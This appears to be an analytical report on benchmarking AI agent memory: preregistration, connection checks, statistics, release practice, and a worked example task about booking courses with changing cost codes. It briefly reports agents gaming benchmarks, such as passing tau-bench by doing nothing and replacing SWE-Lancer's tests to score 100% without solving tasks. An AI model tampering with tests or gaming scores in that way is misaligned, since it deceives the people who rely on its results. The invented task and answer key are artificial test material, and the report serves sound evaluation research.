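Before the test, each product loads a corpus of earlier sessions. The first version had 196 documents, and an embedding search always placed the right session in its top ten results. It was unclear whether a product had searched badly or the agent had never searched, so Agent-memory-bench enlarged the corpus to 4,900 documents.

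| Search | 196 documents | 4,900 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, right session first | 48.5% | 18.2% |
| Embedding search, right session in the top ten | 100% | 87.9% |

These percentages are consistent with 33 tasks, which would mean the embedding search now misses four. That still leaves little room for a better product to stand out on this measure. At least some of the added documents are synthetic, and the authors checked that none contains a key term from any task. This keeps the new documents from giving away an answer, but it also makes them easier for a search to rule out than the old sessions in a real project, dozens of which might mention timezones.

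During the test, the agents can read the memory but not write to it, so that one run can't save its solution for the next to find. A good score therefore wouldn't show that a product helps an agent decide what to save while it works.

Agent-memory-bench also varies what the corpus contains. For the timezone task, the corpus could hold the correct rule, no rule, an old rule with its dated replacement, two undated notes that disagree, or a confident rule about a different part of the program. According to the benchmark's *Leaderboard*, 65% of the scored runs use one of the last four. If the correct rule were always present, the benchmark could not detect a product that makes agents worse when their records are bad.

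Agent-memory-bench counts damage whenever a product fails a run that the agent without memory solved. Some of these failures will be due to chance. If the agent solves a task half the time without memory, two identical runs will show a success followed by a failure 25% of the time. Counting "damage" from the placebo the same way would show roughly how much to expect by chance.

### The plan and the frozen settings

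Preregistration means publishing the question, predictions, measures and exclusion rules before collecting the data. Medical researchers use it to stop themselves from choosing whichever analysis makes their results look best. That risk applies here because two products and five kinds of corpus allow ten comparisons with the baseline. If memory made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

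The harness will not start a measured run while the plan has uncommitted changes. Agent-memory-bench allows corrections to be added to a plan but does not allow its numbers to be changed, and it keeps wrong predictions next to the results. It also sets a minimum effect in advance and reports any smaller effect as noise.

The authors still know something about how their product performs. By the end of August 2026, they had already run five pilots, several other trials and one full test of every condition. They now treat the full test as calibration because its corpus was too easy. That reason is good and does not depend on which product won, but they made the decision after seeing results. New tasks from an outside author would give a cleaner test.

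DreamBench-SWE shows how a preregistered plan can constrain the way an author interprets results. In its main comparison, Singh's own memory design passed 95 of 180 attempts and a simple store of the original text passed 89 (p = 0.52), so Singh reports that the study did not show a difference. The plan also required the agent without memory to pass at least 80% of the preparatory sessions, so that later failures could be clearly attributed to memory. The agent passed 287 of 360, or 79.7%. Someone setting the threshold afterwards could easily have chosen 75%, but Singh reports the miss and accepts that some of the later failures may have other causes.

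A plan is of little use if the products' settings can change after it is published. According to agent-memory-bench's *Submit & reproduce*, the authors record a hash of each product's configuration, and any later change requires a new run. They also invite each vendor to review its settings, and they publish the reply or report that there was none. This review might have caught the mistakes that Zep found in Mem0's adapter. But if a vendor doesn't reply, its product runs with settings that a competitor chose.

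### When the memory never connects

Older versions of Claude Code could start a session before the memory server had connected, run without its tools and still report success. The log then looks as if the model had chosen not to search. After this happened to the authors, they added a connection check. A product's tools must appear in the session's record, its files must match their hashes, and no condition may have another's tools. If one condition fails the check, the harness drops that run of the task for all conditions.

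Dropping these runs can flatter an unreliable product, because a static file has no server that can fail to connect. In this invented example, a product fails to connect in 20 of 100 runs, and its instructions then send the agent looking for missing tools:

| Runs | Solved with the product | Solved with the static file |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with a connection | 48 (60%) | 44 (55%) |
| 20 without a connection | 6 (30%) | 11 (55%) |
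| All 100 | 54 (54%) | 55 (55%) |

The product leads by five points if the harness drops the failures and trails by one if it keeps them. The authors therefore plan to publish an intention-to-treat result, which keeps the failures, beside the main one. The term comes from medical trials, where researchers count every patient in the group they were assigned to, including those who never took the drug. The main result shows what the memory does when it works, while the intention-to-treat result is closer to what a buyer would experience. But the intention-to-treat result is unfair to the product if the benchmark's own set-up caused the failures.

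The harness retries a session that fails to connect, regardless of whether the agent solved the task. This avoids favouring good results, but a product that often needs a second attempt will look reliable in both analyses unless the authors also publish the number of retries.

In a second preregistered study, Singh planned to compare six systems against a no-memory baseline. Three failed their checks before the test began: Mem0 with its default settings and two versions of another product, Supermemory. Singh kept them in the analysis and gave each a p-value of 1, which counts as no evidence, not as a loss.

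Keeping the places made the test stricter for the other three systems. The Holm correction, which adjusts for testing several comparisons, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. It therefore multiplied the three remaining p-values by 6, 5 and 4 instead of 3, 2 and 1. All three systems still clearly beat no memory, and the largest corrected p-value was 0.0013.

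One of them was a version of Mem0 that stores the original text without extracting facts. It passed 97 of 180 attempts, although the version with the same name had passed only 20 in the first study. The agent without memory passed 21 both times, so the tasks had not become easier. The earlier score would be expected if the stored text had not reached the agent intact, but a reader who saw only that score could have concluded that Mem0 was useless for these tasks.

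### What outsiders can check

The leaderboard was still empty on 31 August 2026, and no official result seems to have appeared since. The benchmark therefore offers no evidence yet about whether recall or MemPalace helps.

Outsiders can already re-score the trial runs with one command, which recomputes the passes, costs and dropped runs from the published session logs and requires no account or payment. Rerunning the trials is harder. Four conditions (no memory, placebo, static file and text search) need only Claude Code and access to a model. To run recall, an outsider also has to supply a database, a key for an embedding service and a finished index. There is no complete list of software versions, and the published runs used a local copy of recall. Agent-memory-bench acknowledges that it "fails its own rule" on reproduction. Even a complete package would depend on a hosted model, which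 is why Singh calls any live rerun of DreamBench-SWE a new experiment.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail, a standard that the published logs partly meet. The Agent Memory Challenge (2026), another leaderboard, withholds its gold answers and the participants' logs. This makes it harder to train a system on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from re-scoring the results.

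### The authors' own product

The authors disclose that they make recall and promise to publish results in which it loses. The product appears to be RE-call, a memory server that requires a separate licence for commercial use, so they could profit from a good result. Their approach is still more open to correction than the usual vendor announcement. Memori Labs (2026), for example, announced a LoCoMo score of 81.95% for its own product, 78.94% for Zep and 62.47% for Mem0. The figure for Zep matches neither Mem0's earlier test nor Zep's own.

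Preregistration cannot correct for the choice of tests, however. RE-call's main selling points are that it marks superseded facts and declines to answer when the evidence is weak. Most of the misleading corpora test these abilities, which are worth testing, but a product that is mainly good at finding information has fewer chances to do well. The authors plan to publish results for each kind of corpus, which would let readers weigh them differently.

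The choice of baseline also affects how large a product's lead looks. thenote.app's *I Gave Claude Code a Brain*, a summary of an earlier RE-call experiment, reports success rates of 58.3% with RE-call, 50.0% with no memory and 36.1% with a static file. RE-call's lead is 22 points over the file but only eight over no memory. If each condition had 36 runs, the smallest number that fits these percentages, the eight-point lead is a difference of three runs. In agent-memory-bench, the products get the static file too, which should make the choice of baseline matter less, but readers should still compare each product with the no-memory condition.

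The authors also control what appears on the leaderboard. Its page mentions "held" products but leaves out their results, and does not explain who decides to hold a result or why. Without a published rule for holding results, the promise to publish every result is hard to rely on.

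## A worked specification for a benchmark that others can rerun

None of the benchmarks above tests changed facts, interrupted work and deletion together in a form that outsiders can fully rerun. A small team could build one, and the invented example below shows how. In each task, an agent must use the latest version of a fact, finish a job after a restart, and stop revealing information the user has deleted.

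### One task and its scoring rule

The nurse's employer pays for her training, and every course booking needs a cost code. The code changes twice. The agent's session ends after it has booked two of the four courses. She then asks it to delete her union membership number. The harness restarts the agent with only its saved files, and she asks it to finish booking the courses.

```
task        courses-0412, version 1.0.0, seed 90412
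history
  2 March   cost code K-4417; member number 58213907
  9 March   cost code K-9052; book courses A, B, C and D
            A and B booked with K-9052; session ends
  16 March  cost code K-6380 for new bookings
            delete the member number
restart     keep the saved files and the booking database
request     23 March: finish booking my courses
question    afterwards: what is my member number?
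end state   A: K-9052   B: K-9052   C: K-6380   D: K-6380
            no other change to the database
twin        the same task without the deletion
```

The code changes again after the first two bookings, so the database holds only an outdated code, and an agent that copies it will get C and D wrong. If the last change had come earlier, the database would have revealed the answer, which is the kind of leak that MERIT's generator checks for.

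```
new      = bookings at the end, minus bookings at the restart

resumed  = A and B are unchanged, and new holds C and D once each
current  = new is not empty, and every code in new is K-6380
deleted  = the number is in none of the replies or tool calls
           after the restart, and the twin's answer contains it
clean    = nothing else in the database has changed

passed   = resumed and current and deleted and clean
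```

The program removes spaces and hyphens before looking for the number. If the agent asks for confirmation before booking, the harness sends a reply to go ahead, so the agent does not fail for asking.

The table shows how five agents would score. The first four answer correctly in the twin.

| What the agent does | Resumed | Current | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books C and D with K-6380 and doesn't give the number | Pass | Pass | Pass |
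| Books C and D with K-9052, copied from A and B | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Books all four courses again with K-6380 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Books C and D correctly, then gives the number | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Does nothing and answers nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Without the twin, the last agent would pass the deletion check. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found this fault in the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

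Every system receives the same recorded history and acts only after the restart. A live conversation would be more realistic, because an agent's own replies affect what it later has to remember, but it is harder to repeat. In *Beyond Prompts*, Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) generated a long live conversation from a fixed seed, but agents that wrote longer replies needed less filler text, so the conversation still differed between systems. *EvalMem* (2026) describes a test that lets each conversation develop freely but makes sure the same facts come up. Its simulated user is GPT-4o, so a rerun depends on a hosted model.

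Planted codes also make failures easier to trace. *EvalMem* first used an ordinary search to check whether a fact had reached a memory store, but the search missed 29.8% of the facts that were there. Those misses would have made retrieval errors look like errors in writing to memory. If a system can export its records as text, a program can search them for the code "K-6380".

### What the score should support

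The claim for this benchmark might read: "In office tasks with a history of a few sessions, an agent with this memory system and this model uses the current version of a changed fact, finishes interrupted work without repeating it, and does not reveal a deleted value when asked for it." It doesn't cover months of use, a stable character, or deleted data that remains on disk.

Many benchmarks lack this kind of precision. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of continuity are. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers,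 their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. All the reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the memory benchmarks above.

Zhu and colleagues applied two tests of validity to ten popular agent benchmarks. A task is valid if only agents with the ability being tested can complete it, and a scoring rule is valid if it passes only agents that have completed the task. Seven benchmarks failed the task test, seven failed the scoring test, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

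**Expert review.** Two people who did not write the tasks should work out the end state from the history without seeing the answer key. They should first check every template the generator uses, because one faulty template affects all its tasks, and then check a random sample of finished tasks. Finding no errors in 60 tasks would still be consistent with an error rate of about 5%, by the approximation used for leaks in the section on deletion.

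**Controls.** Before testing any real product, the developers should run systems whose results they can predict:

| Control | Resumed | Current | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that follows the key | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent with no memory | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Agent with the full history, minus anything deleted | High | High | High |
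| Store that returns only the oldest version of a fact | High | Near 0% | High |
| Store that ignores deletion requests | High | High | Low |

Any other result suggests a fault in the tasks or the scorer. Surprising results from real agents need checking too. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the target server directly, without carrying out the attack.

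If "current" measures what its name suggests, systems that score well on it should also score well on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions. Their "deleted" scores should correlate less strongly with their scores on those questions. Only 35.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with similar ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 56 AI benchmarks. A good comparison needs many systems, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 systems, the interval is still 0.62 to 0.90.

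The strongest evidence that a benchmark predicts performance in real use would come from volunteers who used several of the tested systems for a few months. Researchers could count how often each agent used an outdated fact, repeated finished work or revealed deleted information, and check whether the benchmark had predicted the differences between agents. A new benchmark is unlikely to have this evidence, so its first release should state that nobody has tested whether its scores predict real performance.

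There is good reason to doubt that the link would be strong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Cost codes are exact, but much of what people want an agent to remember, such as the nurse's growing dislike of early starts, is not. A perfect score here would not show that an agent can keep track of such things.

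### How many tasks are enough

Two systems that take the same test can be compared task by task, as in McNemar's test. The number of tasks needed depends on how often the systems disagree, meaning that one passes and the other fails. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests on long videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. Rearranged to give the number of tasks n, it becomes:

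n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × d / δ² ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

Here d is the share of tasks that only one of the two systems passes, and δ is the difference in their pass rates. The 1.960 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and the 0.842 to a power of 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five. If d is 10%, detecting a five-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 314 tasks, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,963.

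| Tasks on which the systems disagree | To detect 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 | 872 | 1,963 |
| 20% | 628 | 1,745 | 3,926 |
| 30% | 942 | 2,617 | 5,888 |

Developers can estimate d from a small pilot. They can also solve the formula for the smallest gap an existing test can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark, does this for its own leaderboard. Its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of its 322 items. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest gap it can reliably detect between them is 3.6 points, but the largest actual gap is 2.8 points.

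The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same template are not. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, adjusts its sample size for this. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of tasks per template and r is the correlation, within a template, of the differences between the two systems. With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so 314 tasks become 597. The example benchmark should therefore have about 600 tasks from 60 templates. The benchmark's authors should check the assumed correlation in the pilot.

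Smaller groups of tasks need their own rule. The *Qistas* analysis program labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs of items "insufficient sample" and does not test it. Putting the rule in the program prevents authors from making an exception for an interesting result.

Repeating each task also reduces uncertainty, but only the part that comes from variation between runs. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for repeats for a different reason. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to repair or work around than one that fails different tasks each time, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish the two. The Princeton researchers use five runs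 per task, which still count as one task in the formula.

A developer who wants to show that a cheaper memory system is as good as an expensive one needs an equivalence test, which checks that the difference between them lies within a margin set in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for models that developers have shrunk to save money. If the two systems disagree on 10% of tasks and the margin is two points, the standard formula gives a minimum of about 2,140 tasks even when the true difference is zero, so a test of 600 tasks could not support a claim of equivalence.

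### What to release

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data | All tasks and twins, with a version number and a hash for each file |
| Generator | The code, templates and seeds that reproduce the public data exactly |
| Container | The harness, booking tool and database, with every software version fixed |
| Model | The exact open-weight model file and its hash, with the server settings and hardware |
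| Saved outputs | Every reply, tool call, retrieved record and final database, including those from failed runs |
| Scorer tests | Sample outputs with known verdicts, including the five agents above |
| Licences | Permission to use, change and share the data and the code |
| Error log | Every reported fault, the tasks it affects and the correction |
| Cost | Tokens, computing time and money for one full run |

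Each memory system also needs a published adapter, preferably one that its own developers have approved.

The container keeps the tasks from changing after release. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and later changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

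Saved outputs let others re-score a benchmark without rerunning the models. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) released the raw scores of all 19 models it tested, so anyone can recompute its tables on an ordinary computer. The data has a CC BY 4.0 licence and the code an MIT licence, both of which allow reuse. For the example benchmark, releasing the final databases and full replies would let outsiders apply a corrected scoring rule as well as repeat the original one.

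Version numbers need more care in a benchmark than in ordinary software. The International Network recommends the common three-part scheme, in which 2.0.0 marks a major redesign, 1.1.0 an addition and 1.0.1 a bug fix. Correcting one gold end state counts as a bug fix, but it can change every system's score. Developers should therefore quote the full version number with every result, and maintainers should re-score all saved outputs after each correction.

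The pinned model gives everyone a common reference result. Batch-invariant inference, described in the section on LongMemEval, should make that result repeatable on the same hardware and software. Developers can also add results from stronger hosted models.

A full test of one system would take 600 × 2 × 5 = 6,000 runs. Each run has five steps (three sessions of history, a request and a question), so the full test has about 30,000 steps. If each step costs as much as an average MERIT episode, about $0.0018, the total is roughly $55. A larger model could cost many times more, so the release should report the measured cost.

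### Open tasks and contamination

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find errors in the answer key, as Penfield Labs did with LoCoMo. It also means the tasks and answers can end up in the training data of later models (contamination). Random cost codes prevent a model from answering from general knowledge, but they don't prevent a model trained on these tasks from reproducing the answers.

Bean and colleagues recommend a canary string, a unique piece of text in every file that lets AI companies find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. This works only if the companies cooperate. Bean and colleagues also suggest keeping some tasks private and generating new ones with a program.

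The example benchmark can generate new tasks on demand. Developers would submit their finished systems by a deadline. The organisers would then generate 600 tasks from a new seed, run the test and publish the seed. Developers could not have trained their systems on those tasks, and anyone could regenerate them afterwards to check the results. If the organisers sell a memory system, they should take the seed from something outside their control, such as a lottery draw after the deadline.

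Developers can still tune their memory systems to familiar templates when the seeds change, so 15 of the 60 templates should stay private. This is roughly in line with the International Network's rule of thumb, which reserves 20% to 30% of items for the final evaluation. The tasks must be split by template so that nearly identical ones don't appear in both sets. A system that does much worse on the private templates has probably been tuned to the public ones, although the private templates could also be harder. A small gap is weak evidence of tuning because it could be due to chance. If a system passes about 80% of tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of seven points between 450 public and 150 private tasks, or more if tasks from the same template tend to pass or fail together.

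Outsiders can't check the answers to private tasks, and testing a hosted model sends the tasks to the company that runs it. The organisers could reduce the first problem by publishing the private templates and saved outputs after a year, then writing new templates. An independent tester could also hold the private templates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme of this kind in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and NIST tests models on them without releasing the data for training. So far, the programme covers models that process both pictures and text, in areas such as genomics, but does not test agent memory.

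Private answers also need a sandbox like agent-memory-bench's. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without solving anything. The example benchmark should therefore keep its answer key and run its scorer on a separate machine.

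### Official guidance

The most relevant US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. It does not seem to have published a final version. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs as an optional trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when they should be a basic requirement for agents.

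A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, which needs wider error bars. For the example benchmark, that population would be all the tasks that such templates could produce. No error bar on the score accounts for the uncertainty in generalizing from those tasks to real office work.

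The International Network published its guidance in July 2026, with ten members contributing, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, calculate how many items to use, tune and test on separate data, and keep full logs with the model version and settings. The guidance is for people who run existing tests, and it doesn't cover building new ones or the problems specific to agents. It also cites the EU's stricter General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

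NIST has drafted guidance for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment until 6 October.
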